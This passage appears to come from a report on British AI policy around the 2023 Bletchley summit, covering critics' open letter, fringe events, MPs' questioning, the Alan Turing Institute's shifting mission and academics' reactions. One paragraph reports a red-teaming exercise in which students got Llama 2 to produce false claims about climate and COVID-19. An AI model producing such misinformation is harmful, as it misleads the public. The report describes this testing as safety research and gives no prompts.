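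The Ada Lovelace Institute probably did not sign either. None of the three organisers named it as a signatory, and neither did Computer Weekly in its longer list. These lists were partial, so its absence is not proof, but it was one of the best-known British bodies in the field and would have been an odd name to leave out if it had signed.

This does not mean the Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed with the letter. Two days later it signed a communique that included both of the letter's criticisms, and it worked with one of the letter's organisers on events in the same week. Organisations could also sign the letter and still attend the summit. The AI Now Institute did both, and signed the communique too.

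### The events alongside the summit

The government had held preparatory events with the Turing, the British Academy, the Royal Society and the trade body techUK. Critics and researchers organised several more. According to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), the campaign group The Citizens planned a "People's AI Summit". The AI and Society Forum met at the Wellcome Collection in London on 31 October to bring together civil society and AI experts before the summit, according to Monckton Chambers' *AI and Society Forum event* (2023). The letter's three organisers were due to speak there, and Connected by Data planned a session on writing "an alternative agenda" for Bletchley.

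The AI Fringe was larger and less of a protest. It ran from 30 October to 3 November, at the British Library and elsewhere, and brought industry, academics and civil society together in public. Its organisers presented it as a complement to the summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute edited the chapter on civil society's views in the report that followed, with contributions from Connected by Data, the Open Data Institute and others. The contributors called AISI's focus on advanced systems "too narrow" and wanted it to study products already in use, including in hospitals and government. They also proposed a bill on AI at work and a role for the public in AISI's decisions.

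Some of the same criticism came from business. The industry chapter of the AI Fringe report, edited by the AI company Faculty, argued that talk of exceptional future scenarios drew attention away from AI's immediate effects. It called on the government to put public concerns about present-day AI first, while still providing for existential risks. The reasons were partly commercial, since people are slow to adopt technology they distrust. Each chapter is a synthesis that does not bind the organisations behind it, but the overlap shows that unease about the summit's priorities went beyond campaign groups.

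Connected by Data also tried to show that the public could take part. It set up the People's Panel on AI, a group of 11 people. The Sortition Foundation chose them at random to be broadly representative. The panel spent the week attending Fringe events, questioning experts and following news from Bletchley. Its first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens, as Davies reported in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023). The members also wanted a British system of governance with citizens "at the heart of decision making". The Ada Lovelace Institute was one of four organisations that supported the project.

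Eleven people cannot represent the country, and members who have spent a week on a citizens' panel may well end up favouring citizen involvement. The panel is better evidence of whether people with no background in AI can discuss its governance at short notice. One member, Janet, recalled being told during a session that ordinary citizens could not understand the technology. She replied that they could still ask what it was worth and whether society wanted it.

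### The government's reply to MPs

On 8 November Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, gave evidence on the summit to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Nobody mentioned the letter, but the MPs put both of its charges to them (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

Clifford denied that the summit had ignored bias. AISI staff had opened each roundtable with a presentation, and in the one on social harms they showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when the wording of a question suggested that the user was working class. Asked whether bias was a safety risk, Clifford said, "I think it is". He also refused to separate short-term from long-term risks, arguing that companies would release new models in 2024 after spending perhaps 10 to 100 times as much on them as on GPT-4, and that nobody could predict what those models would be able to do.

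This rebuts the claim that the summit was only about a remote future. But Clifford also told the MPs that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk", and that governments still disagreed about whether bias and discrimination counted as safety issues. His working definition of safety covered who has access to a system's powerful capabilities and whether the system does what its user intends. That definition leaves out many present harms. If an employer buys a program to cut staff costs and it unfairly selects older workers for dismissal, the program may still be doing what the employer intends.

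Mian was less consistent. He told the committee that safety "includes issues that are presenting now". A few minutes earlier he had given the deployment of AI as his example of "non-safety issues", which he said existing regulators would handle under the White Paper. Most of the harms in the open letter come from deployment.

Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, therefore asked whether those regulators had the powers they needed. Mian said the department had seen no evidence that they lacked any, and that there were no plans for an AI bill. Clark asked whether the Electoral Commission could stop deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) from disrupting an election. Mian had no answer and said the department was considering the question. Clark told him it would be a "bizarre" coincidence if no regulator's powers needed changing for AI. Clark also raised the government's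 voluntary standard for public bodies to disclose their use of algorithms, which by his count had produced only six reports in more than a year.

The officials had a reasonable case for waiting. Mian pointed out that Parliament had just passed the Online Safety Act and was considering bills on data protection and digital markets, so the law was already changing. Clifford argued that, outside frontier models, AI mostly makes familiar problems bigger. A medicine, for example, has to be safe whether a person or a machine designed it. He also argued that regulators need skills and staff more than new powers.

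That works where there is a strong regulator, as for medicines, but it works badly for recruitment and employment, where the Ada Lovelace Institute had found in July that no regulator had comprehensive oversight. Being dismissed by an algorithm was the first example in the open letter. The government had therefore only partly answered the criticism that its focus was too narrow. It could show that the summit had discussed bias in frontier models, but for the simpler systems that employers, lenders and police forces already used, it was relying on powers it had not shown to be adequate.

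Clifford gave a better reply to the suspicion that big companies were writing the rules for their own benefit. The new testing applied to a few very large developers and not to small firms, on the principle that anyone "building something unusually powerful" should "face unusual scrutiny". A company trying to keep out competitors would be unlikely to ask for rules that apply only to itself. Still, the commitments were voluntary, and Clifford accepted that the companies could in theory "walk away" from them the next day.

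The charge of exclusion got a much less substantial response. When the Labour MP Dawn Butler said that some organisations had felt left out, Mian answered that the reporting had been "slightly overdone". He said the division between civil society groups concerned with the present and technical groups concerned with existential risk was "massively oversold", and correctly added that the published list of attendees did not fit it. He also mentioned the government's work with the Turing, the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK.

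But the letter's signatories had complained that the government left out workers and the communities AI affects, not that it invited the wrong kind of expert. Two learned societies, a research institute and a trade body represent neither group. Neither witness mentioned trade unions. The government's wish to keep the summit small explains why most organisations could not come, but not why the list included 40 industry bodies and no unions.

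The committee also uncovered that the government had disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in September. Neil Lawrence, who signed the letter, had been the board's interim chair. Mian said the members' terms had simply ended. Clark said it was normal to replace people when that happened.

Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2023–24* credits the letter with "forcing politicians to address the role of workers and civil society" in AI. The hearing supports only the part about civil society. The letter was widely covered, and Connected by Data counted more than 50 media appearances within a week from its work around the summit. The letter had made no specific legal demand, but in April 2024 the TUC published a proposal for a law to protect workers from AI.

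## The Alan Turing Institute as a partner of government

The Alan Turing Institute helped the government prepare for the Bletchley summit, attended it, and publicly welcomed AISI. Researchers connected with the institute were often more critical than its leadership. Some disagreed with ministers about how long regulation could wait, and one argued that the summit had avoided the most important issue, who controls the technology. The institute's work with the government did not stop a new technology secretary from telling it in 2025 to put defence and national security at the core of its work.

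### The consultation, the summit and AISI's launch

The Turing was one of six partners in the official consultation before the summit. The others were the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK, the Founders Forum (a network of technology entrepreneurs) and the British Standards Institution. According to the UK government, hundreds of people and organisations took part, and ministers attended most of the 24 events.

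Participants broadly agreed that the risks on the summit's agenda mattered, but added others that had little to do with the newest models. Fraudsters were already using generative AI for phishing, for example. Some participants wanted a "socio-technical" approach, and some saw a role for social scientists in understanding bias. There was also a warning that complicated rules would favour technology giants over small firms.

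The government did not say who made each point, and some points may have come from a single person. Readers therefore can't tell from its summary what the Turing's own staff argued for. A consultation partner helps collect other people's opinions. That role suits a national institute, but it is a poor way for the institute to argue for its own views.

Jean Innes, then the Turing's chief executive, gave a clearer idea of its position a week before the summit, at a public discussion held by Chatham House, an international affairs think tank. She said people might worry so much about AI that they would not use it, a risk nobody else on the panel had mentioned. The Turing was "fundamentally optimistic" about the technology, she said, but society had to manage the risks to get the benefits. She described the debate about risks as polarised and said "it's not either/or". She said governments had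 to address all the risks, and needed help from big companies, start-ups and civil society.

Francine Bennett, the interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, was on the same panel. She also thought that extreme and everyday risks belonged together, but concluded that the summit's focus was "a bit too narrow" and might distract from things the country already knew how to do, such as giving regulators more capacity. Innes, by contrast, said she was "really pleased" with the focus the government had brought to a complicated set of questions.

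Two people could agree that both kinds of risk mattered and still disagree about the government's programme, because "not either/or" did not settle what should come first. Bennett was more specific and named something she thought the government was neglecting.

Innes welcomed AISI in similar terms on 2 November. In a statement that the UK government published with its launch announcement, she said that to benefit from AI, societies must be confident "that risks are being addressed". She offered AISI the Turing's expertise and its links with universities, and mentioned Britain's record of work on "AI safety, ethics and standards".

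The statement was one of 17 that accompanied the announcement, mostly from governments, companies and trade or university bodies. A strong objection would be unusual in a press release of this kind, but a statement could still hint at reservations. Innes's reference to ethics was milder than the comment from Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who said it was vital to address the "current challenges AI presents" as well as risks from technology that did not yet exist.

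The government promised little in return. AISI would "look to work closely" with the Turing, but the announcement included no joint project, budget or exchange of staff. By contrast, the government said it had already agreed partnerships with the US AI Safety Institute and Singapore.

National security was an obvious subject for joint work. The Turing has a research centre in this field, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), and AISI planned to test whether models could help criminals and attackers. But AISI would have been the stronger partner, because AI companies had promised the government access to their models and AISI had priority on a new national network of supercomputers. The Turing could offer researchers and contacts, but AISI could also recruit researchers and approach those contacts itself.

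### Cohn and Wheeler on acting early

Several people associated with the Turing signed the open letter to Sunak, though the institute itself almost certainly did not. Others commented in their own names. On 26 October, after Sunak's speech at the Royal Society, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* included comments from Anthony Cohn, a professor at the University of Leeds who led the Turing's work on foundation models.

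Cohn thought existential risks were "certainly not imminent", but he wanted governments to start preparing rules at once. He argued that rules for AI would have to be international as well as national, and that international agreements are complex and hard to reach, so governments should open negotiations well before they need the result. Deepfakes and misinformation added urgency, because Britain and other countries expected important elections in 2024. Until there were laws, he wanted guidelines for responsible use. Even if unenforceable, they would show companies what the law might later require.

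This put Cohn at odds with Sunak, who wanted to understand the technology before writing laws for it. Cohn replied that governments should start sooner because regulation is hard to get right. People could accept this argument however likely they think extinction or another catastrophe is, but it assumes that early negotiations would produce something useful. Diplomats who settle detailed rules for a quickly changing technology may have to reopen them a year later, a problem Cohn's comments did not address.

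He welcomed what he saw as the government's attention to nearer-term risks, "particularly from frontier AI systems", and approved of AISI and its plan to publish evaluations. He also wanted research into certification. A certificate would show a hospital or school that a product had met a definite standard, not just what a model had done in a test. A week later, in AISI's founding document, the government ruled out certifying any system as safe.

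Nicole Wheeler, the University of Birmingham biosecurity researcher who had supported the summit's focus, was also a Turing Fellow, an affiliation for university academics. She took extreme risks more seriously than Cohn did. She thought the government's paper on frontier AI had not exaggerated these risks, and that safeguards had to be in place well before anyone was sure that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) was coming.

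But Wheeler objected strongly when Sunak gave detecting benefit fraud as an example of AI for social good. She said that a system in Michigan had falsely accused more than 30,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, and that one in Australia had accused around 400,000 between 2015 and 2019. People with little money find it hard to challenge a decision by software whose workings are secret.

Wheeler then argued that governments were "behind the curve in tackling concrete harms caused by AI today" and should not let the same thing happen with existential risks. She saw the failures over benefits in Michigan and Australia as a reason to act early on extreme risks as well, whereas the open letter had treated attention to remote risks as a distraction. The two kinds of risk are not quite alike, because governments could learn from thousands of victims in Michigan and Australia and nobody can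 learn about extinction that way, though Wheeler would probably say that this makes waiting even worse.

Two of her other points challenged the design of the government's programme. She wanted outside evaluation to be a condition of releasing a model, whereas AISI would rely on companies to agree voluntarily. She also thought that models built for specific tasks in biology were then more dangerous than frontier models, although she expected this to change. If she was right, a programme that selected models by their general ability could miss the most dangerous ones in her field, though the summit's scope did allow for a few specialised systems.

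### David Leslie on who controls AI

David Leslie, who led the Turing's research on ethics, made a more fundamental criticism in two articles he wrote with colleagues for the Harvard Data Science Review. He was also a professor at Queen Mary University of London, where in June 2024 he led an event to launch the policy forum of the journal's special issue on generative AI, according to the university.

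The first, *Future Shock* (Leslie and Perini, 2024), described an international crisis in AI policy. The public was increasingly worried about how fast companies were releasing generative AI, and governments had no effective way to respond. This was surprising because people in government, industry, universities and civil society had spent years developing standards and policies for responsible AI.

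Leslie and Perini argued that the failure occurred partly because governments did not properly enforce existing laws on data protection and intellectual property, regulators lacked the capacity to deal with AI, and the public had too little say in the writing of technical standards. They also argued that some companies used talk of ethics to avoid real constraints, and that some states helped them by deregulating.

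The rest of the explanation was about scale. As models grew, the computing power behind them cost more, and it became harder to know what was in their training data or how they worked. Companies then sold these models very widely and quickly, which exposed far more people to any faults or misuse. Only a few corporations had the data, computing power and skills to do this. Leslie and Perini argued that these corporations paced development according to commercial values, and that their success could concentrate power further.

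The second article, *Frontier AI, power, and the public interest* by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, applied this to the summit. It began by recalling that in 2023 ministers had presented frontier AI as a turning point in history that would bring enormous benefits or irreparable harm. They had then produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes of conduct and "light-touch" safety institutes. These measures seemed "vastly out of sync" with the problem governments said they were solving.

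Leslie and his 16 co-authors thought that testing models before release had taken up too much of the discussion at Bletchley. They thought the deeper questions were who decides which systems to develop and when and where to use them, and who benefits or suffers as a result. If AISI tested a new model and found nothing dangerous, the result would be useful, but a company would still have decided on its own to build the model and on what terms schools and hospitals could have it. If the test did find a danger, AISI had no power to stop the release.

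At the summit, Amba Kak had made a similar argument about corporate power, but Leslie and his colleagues proposed a much larger remedy. They wanted the world to treat AI as a "global public utility", under democratic control and with communities helping to set its agenda. A private company may run a public utility such as water or electricity, but public authorities supervise it because everyone depends on it.

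The diagnosis is more convincing than the proposal to run AI as a utility. Water and electricity companies serve a known area, where a national regulator can inspect their pipes and cables and control their prices. The leading AI companies are mostly American and sell worldwide, and no global body has anything like the authority to run their products as a utility. Governments could take smaller steps against the same problem, such as through competition law or publicly owned computing power.

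Someone who fears extinction might agree with much of the complaint about Bletchley, since voluntary promises are a strange response to frontier AI if it could do irreparable harm of any kind. But a person worried mainly about loss of control could be satisfied with compulsory tests and a power to halt training, while Leslie and his colleagues would still object if the same few companies went on setting the agenda.

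These articles show how far apart views within the Turing could be, although they were academic work and did not commit it to anything. Innes had looked forward to collaborating with AISI, but within about a year the Turing's head of ethics research was citing such bodies as evidence that governments had done too little.

### Why the government built a new body

The Alan Turing Institute was already the UK's national institute for AI when the government set up the Taskforce and then AISI. Ministers used that title for the Turing in the announcement that gave the frontier AI safety work to another body, but they did not explain in it why the Turing had not received the work.

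Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, wanted to wind down the Turing's functions and fund a new national laboratory called Sentinel. They published their joint report on 13 June 2023, five days before the government named Ian Hogarth to chair the Taskforce. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) proposed that Sentinel would "test, understand and control safe AI". Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* quoted the report's verdict that the Turing had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge".

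According to a passage reproduced in *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sentinel would "fill the space" of the Turing with a wider remit, much more money and better governance. It would be an elite public laboratory with close links to private companies.

AISI resembled this plan in being a well-funded public body with links to AI companies. But the government did not close the Turing, and AISI's remit was narrower than the one Blair and Hague proposed for Sentinel. Given its timing, the report could plausibly have influenced ministers, but the Taskforce had its £100 million two months before the report came out.

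The five-yearly review of the Turing, published in April 2024, supported part of the criticism. The independent panel found clear value in the institute's work but called its governance structure a "hindrance", as Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported. By then, more than a dozen universities backed the institute alongside its main public funder. The review came too late to have caused the 2023 decision, though the problems it described had presumably existed for some time. The panel also disagreed with Blair and Hague on the main point and recommended five more years of funding. In UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, Innes thanked the panel for this recommendation and said it gave the institute a basis for planning further ahead. In the EPSRC report, she looked forward to pushing "the boundaries of data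 science and AI for the public good".

Funding gives some idea of the government's priorities. The Turing's new core grant was £100 million over five years, according to AcademicJobs' *Alan Turing Institute underperformance review*. The Taskforce had received the same sum to cover 18 months. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, noted that the £100 million for AISI was far more than the European Union or the United States had given their equivalents.

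Doubts about the Turing's quality probably explain only part of the decision. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to a sense of crisis and a belief that the technology threatened humanity. A government that feels it is in a crisis wants results within months. The government could hire a team into its own department in a few weeks, as Hogarth did, and direct its work. The Turing, by contrast, was a charity with its own trustees, a broad programme and many universities to satisfy.

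Secrecy may have mattered too, but the Turing already worked with the intelligence agencies, so it had some experience of sensitive subjects. Speed and direct control are more convincing reasons, and even a perfectly managed Turing might have lost the job because of them.

### From Kyle's letter to the new programme

In 2023, as Labour's shadow technology minister, Peter Kyle responded to the Bletchley Declaration by calling for binding requirements on companies that develop powerful AI. By the summer of 2025 he was technology secretary, and he wrote to the Turing to demand a change of direction. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up, says think tank* (2025) quotes him as writing that defence and national security projects "should form a core" of the institute's activities. He also wanted it to have closer relationships with the defence and intelligence communities.

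The Centre for British Progress, the think tank in the headline, published its own criticism a few weeks after Kyle's letter. It accused the Turing of falling behind leading AI research and spreading itself too thinly across subjects such as health, the environment and ethics, while ignoring defence and national security. It called for an entirely new board of trustees, with priority for people from AI, defence and start-ups.

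The Turing has CETaS and partners in intelligence and defence, so the charge that it ignored security is hard to accept. The charge that it spread its work too widely was fairer, and the institute had already partly conceded it. In its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), the chair described a "significant organisational transformation" that would leave the institute with fewer projects, each with a better chance of making a difference.

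In October 2025 the Turing announced a new programme covering defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health. *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (Horton, 2025) called it a major strategic shift. Mark Girolami, the chief scientist, said the institute's purpose was to see that technologies "are adopted in ways that change our country for the better". The programme gave defence the prominence Kyle wanted but kept the other two areas, which the Centre for British Progress had cited as evidence of poor focus.

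Ethics, the third subject on that list, did not get an area of its own, but this doesn't prove that the work stopped. A health project still needs someone to check whether one of the institute's own diagnostic tools works equally well for all patients, and that person may be doing what the institute used to call ethics. Leslie's articles belong to a different kind of research, on what employers, police forces or technology companies do with their tools, which fits less easily into any of the three areas.

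The reorganisation affected up to 140 staff, and about a quarter of projects were closed or moved elsewhere, according to AcademicJobs, a recruitment site whose figures are best treated as rough. An anonymous whistleblowing complaint about the institute also came up in Parliament in September 2025. Lord Vallance, a government minister, replied that UKRI had passed the complaint to the Turing without investigating it, because the Turing was "an independent organisation" and responsible for such matters itself, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). UKRI later received the response to an independent review of the complaint.

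Vallance's answer was legally correct but fits poorly with Kyle's letter. Ministers treated the institute as independent when its staff complained, a few months after Kyle had told it what its core work should be.

### New leaders and a security mission

The institute's leadership changed during these disputes. Innes stepped down in September 2025. The chair, Doug Gurr, left in spring 2026 to lead the Competition and Markets Authority, as reported in Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*. George Williamson, who had previously run a government unit that builds devices for British spy agencies, became chief executive in 2026.

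Williamson inherited the critical midterm review, which UKRI published on 2 April 2026 (UKTN, *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review*, 2026). The panel criticised the institute's value for money and judged that its work did not yet fit national strategy well enough. It recommended a single security mission, which went further than the three areas of the October programme, then only five months old.

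The panel's other recommendations were mostly about how the institute made decisions. The panel said it should choose its priorities more openly, bring back outside scientific advice, and give important stakeholders seats on its board. It should also agree with EPSRC on a way to measure value for money. UKRI said the Turing would have a plan by September 2026, which independent assessors would examine. Charlotte Deane, who oversaw AI at UKRI, said the review recognised the institute's value but that "significant change is needed in some areas".

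Williamson told The Guardian in October that national resilience would be the institute's main focus, from protecting critical systems to detecting disinformation backed by foreign states (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). He warned against depending solely on AI that Britain could not inspect or control. In June the US government had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models, which gave him a recent example. He said the Turing could not match the big companies' spending but could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups to use.

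Williamson also said he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages some people in the industry give for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. In 2023 such remarks often came from critics who wanted more attention to discrimination or unfair dismissal. Williamson, by contrast, set the frontier focus aside mainly because he was concerned about foreign control of technology that British hospitals, infrastructure and armed forces had come to depend on.

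The institute's immediate prospects had improved by 30 November, when reviewers saw progress on value for money and thought the Turing, which was moving towards security, was on the right trajectory. Times Higher Education described the preceding period as "torrid" and noted that some critics had wanted the government to wind the institute down.

This makes the Turing a less likely advocate for attention to present harms, although it had never been a forceful one. Even in 2023, its criticism of government policy came from individuals such as Cohn and Leslie, while its chief executive was diplomatic. It supplied evidence for others to use, including a national survey of attitudes to AI run with the Ada Lovelace Institute. Academics with university posts can keep publishing without the Turing, but they stand to lose a base in the national institute, with colleagues, research money and easy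 access to officials.

Some present harms still fit the new mission, but mainly when they look like threats to the country. The Turing now has a clear reason to study a foreign state's use of deepfakes to disrupt an election. It is much harder to justify research as national resilience when a British employer uses software to decide which workers to dismiss, or a council wrongly flags people for benefit fraud.

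## What university researchers and professional bodies said about the summit

University researchers and professional bodies reacted to the Bletchley summit mostly in short statements, which universities and the Science Media Centre collected for journalists. These collections show the range of opinion but not how common each view was, because they were not surveys.

Researchers and professional bodies disagreed about whether extreme risks from AI are real, whether those risks deserved the first global summit, and whether AI developers had too much influence over it. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. For example, someone can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still object to the developers' influence over the summit.

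### Whether extreme risks are real

BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, issued the flattest denial that AI posed an existential risk. On 7 June 2023, months before the summit, the professional body invited signatures for an open letter that began, "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". More than 1,300 people signed, including Luciano Floridi of the Oxford Internet Institute and Polly Curtis, who ran the think tank Demos. The letter was a reply to two others. One, which Elon Musk had signed, called for a pause in AI development, and the other, from the Centre for AI Safety, called for making the risk of extinction a global priority.

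The BCS signatories wrote that AI would be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". They called for a code of conduct, well-funded regulators, and professional and technical standards for people who work on AI. Rashik Parmar, the chief executive of BCS, wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to build and manage AI, under standards that other countries would recognise. If an employer wanted to release an untested product, an engineer could then refuse by citing the code, much as a doctor can. BCS opposed a pause, arguing that some countries and organisations would ignore it and bad actors would gain an advantage.

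The letter makes a stronger case for professional standards than for the claim in its opening sentence. If a good result depends on the right decisions, wrong ones could lead to a bad result, and the signatories did not explain why a bad result would stop short of catastrophe. The number of signatures adds little support for the opening claim, because people had to accept or reject the whole text, and some may have signed mainly for the standards.

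Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme at Cambridge, took the opposite view in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023). He thought future systems could do catastrophic harm if their developers did not make safety a priority. Part of his reasoning was that it is "exceptionally challenging" to guarantee the safety of a system that can take many kinds of action in an open-ended environment. Nobody can list every situation that an AI agent with internet access might meet, so engineers cannot test it as they would test a lift's brakes, with every load the lift will carry. This is a reason to doubt anyone who rules out a disaster, though it does not show that one is likely. It also limits what a professional licence can do, since a careful and ethical engineer may still not know how such a system will behave.

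Other researchers took positions between these two. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, Ciaran Martin, a professor of public management, said he was not a "doomer" and that killer robots were not top of his list of worries. But the list did include advanced cyberattacks and easier access to biochemical weapons, which were both on the summit's agenda. A person can therefore dismiss the risk of human extinction and still accept much of the government's case, because "extreme risks" covers more than extinction. Heloise Stevance, a research fellow at Oxford, was more dismissive. She thought AI sentience and self-replication were closer to science fiction than real life, although AISI had just announced that it would test models for signs that they could copy themselves.

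Adrian Smith, president of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, attended the summit. He wrote of risks that "may, or may not, emerge", without taking a position on whether they would, and noted that some of the Society's Fellows had warned about existential risk.

### Whether they deserved the first summit

Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, strongly criticised the summit's priorities. He accepted that the declaration, the new institute and the promise of more research looked like achievements, but said that to anyone who knew the earlier research they felt "more like a step in the wrong direction". Researchers had spent a decade studying the ethics, regulation and safety of AI, and had developed technical and policy solutions to the risks of existing systems. He argued that the summit was effectively ignoring all of this work by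 defining safety narrowly around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism.

Mittelstadt agreed that generative AI and foundation models needed more research, and he did not deny that extreme risks exist. But he complained that the government was using the need for research on new systems as an "excuse" not to regulate old ones. This described the government's position fairly, since ministers had no plans for any AI bill. He was less fair about the research, since the government had promised that AISI's work on bias would build on some of it.

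Mercedes Bunz, a professor of digital culture, pointed out in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that public bodies were already trying out AI on citizens in policing, welfare and migration. She recalled the algorithm used by the exam regulator Ofqual, which lowered the grades of disadvantaged students. She wanted a public website listing every AI system in public use, so that people could check what was affecting them. Sunak's reason for delay was that it was hard to regulate something people did not fully understand, but such a list would not require anyone to understand the newest models.

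Defenders of the summit's scope mostly argued that a single meeting could do only so much. Nicole Wheeler, the Birmingham biosecurity researcher, told the Science Media Centre that two days could not cover every safety issue. She thought it right to choose problems that had emerged suddenly, had received relatively little attention and needed countries to act together. Alina Patelli, a computer scientist at Aston University, thought the government had "wisely" limited the number of participants to keep the conversation productive. Martin added that the alternative to Bletchley was "nothing at all" rather than a better event.

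Martin's point explains some of the disagreement. Mittelstadt compared the summit with one that would have used the existing research, while Martin compared it with having no summit, so both could be right. But Martin's comparison is a weak defence of the agenda, because the government had already decided to hold the summit when it chose the agenda, and could have chosen a broader one.

Ben Hawes, a technology policy consultant, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, called the summit "in many ways a success" in *After the Summit*, a paper published by the university's Web Science Institute in December 2023. The summit had produced a declaration that countries such as China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria had joined, and a research institute that American institutions had promised to work with.

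Hawes and Hall then noted that the declaration's signatories had called fairness, privacy, bias and similar issues "critically important" but had put them outside the scope of their resolutions. "For many people, these issues are what's the matter with AI," Hawes and Hall wrote, and they thought it reasonable to argue that the summit should have made them central. But they doubted that the omission had done much damage, because cooperation on long-term risks had not seemed likely anywhere else, and other international bodies had already started work on nearer-term risks.

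Hawes and Hall found it hard to dispute the criticism that the summit had included few organisations that champion human rights. They suggested that critics produce a practical plan for inclusive policymaking, with examples of where it had worked, because this would be more persuasive than appeals to principle.

Hall became chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the summit's critics, in June 2020, according to the University of Southampton's *Professor Dame Wendy Hall appointed Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* (2020). The Nuffield Foundation's *Dame Julie Maxton appointed as Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* names Julie Maxton, the executive director of the Royal Society, as her successor. The British bodies that commented on the summit were therefore not entirely separate, although Hall's paper was more favourable to it than the Ada Lovelace Institute had been.

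Smith was also positive overall, calling the declaration "a foundational document", but he warned that hype about existential risk could distract from privacy, biased decisions, misinformation and changes to work. The Royal Society had tried to bring such problems into the preparations. A week before Bletchley, it held an official meeting where scientists and ministers, including technology secretary Michelle Donelan, discussed near-term risks and how likely they were.

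In the afternoon, postgraduate students in health and climate science tried "red teaming", or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Within a few hours they got Llama 2, a freely available model from Meta, to produce false and misleading scientific information about climate change and COVID-19. The exercise did not test whether anyone would believe or share it. Llama 2 was less capable than GPT-4, so the students had found a possible harm in a model behind the frontier, using a method that frontier safety researchers also use.

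Natasha McCarthy, associate director for policy at the Royal Academy of Engineering, hoped the summit would address long-term risks and also produce "a clear plan of action" for near-term ones, but the declaration contained no such plan.

Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the declaration as "an important step forward" but wrote that attention to frontier AI "must not detract" from work on the concrete harms of systems in use, many of which affect vulnerable people. Hawes and Hall set almost the same condition, writing that the focus on frontier AI should not take away resources or political attention. Neither statement included a way to tell whether this was happening.

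*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which stories about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This counts against the idea that talk of extinction makes the public forget about discrimination, but it does not address Mittelstadt's complaint, which was about what governments do.

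### Whether developers had too much influence

Peta Masters, a computer scientist at King's College London, thought it was in the interests of leading AI developers to "mystify non-specialists", exaggerate what their products could do and hype the dangers, so that they stayed "in the driver's seat" when governments made decisions. If ministers believe that a technology is very dangerous and that only its makers understand it, they will keep asking the makers for advice. Masters considered misinformation the biggest current threat from AI, but saw a greater danger in companies pretending that "only they can protect us from the AI beast".

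This argument explains why a company might talk about the dangers of its own product, which otherwise seems like bad marketing. But a company can profit from a true warning as well as a false one, so the argument does not establish whether the dangers are real. Masters did give a good reason to get independent advice and check the companies' claims, which AISI's founders had said they wanted to do.

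Hawes and Hall thought big technology companies had probably influenced the focus on long-term risks, because such companies had a record of playing down the known risks of AI and heading off regulation. They called this suspicion "reasonable" but offered no direct evidence of such influence at Bletchley.

Felipe Thomaz, who teaches marketing at Oxford, described the summit and a recent US executive order as the result of a successful year of lobbying. He said governments had made it harder for small competitors to enter the market by requiring official approval before companies could test or release a product. But Britain had required no such approval, since the testing agreed at Bletchley was voluntary.

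The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argued that technology executives' financial interests disqualify them from regulating themselves. She called Sunak's public interview with Elon Musk "a mistake".

Supporters of the summit also worried about the companies. Jakob Foerster, an engineering professor at Oxford, was glad that governments were coordinating on safety, but warned that regulation could increase the lead of a few firms. He wanted universities to develop leading AI systems themselves, so that public institutions would be more than a "referee or commentator". David Leslie of the Turing later proposed treating AI as a public utility. Ó hÉigeartaigh's group examined the safety policies that six companies published the week before the summit and found that they lacked key details. He wanted academics, civil society and governments to oversee them.

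BCS's plan would have shifted some authority from employers to a profession, though BCS did not discuss the companies' influence in its letter. Mari Sako, who studies the professions at Oxford, was struck that professional associations had played so little explicit part in the summit, even though their members build and use AI.

The main speakers' positions in 2023 do not line up as two camps:

| Speaker | Are extreme risks real? | Did they deserve the first summit? | Did developers have too much influence? |
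|---|---|---|---|
| Mittelstadt | Did not deny them | No | Did not say |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh | Yes | Welcomed the result, if work on present harms continued | Did not say, but wanted outside oversight |
| Hawes and Hall | Worth studying | Partly: a real gain, but too limited a focus | Probably |
| Masters | Thought companies hyped them | Did not say | Yes |
| BCS | Denied an existential threat | Did not say: the letter came before the agenda | Did not say |
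| Smith | Undecided | Praised the outcome, but warned of distraction | Did not say |
| Wheeler | Yes | Yes | Knew of the criticism, but supported the focus |

BCS and Mittelstadt were answering different questions, so calling both "sceptics" would be misleading. BCS rejected existential risk but did not criticise the summit, whereas Mittelstadt did criticise it, without rejecting existential risk.

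### What they said in 2026

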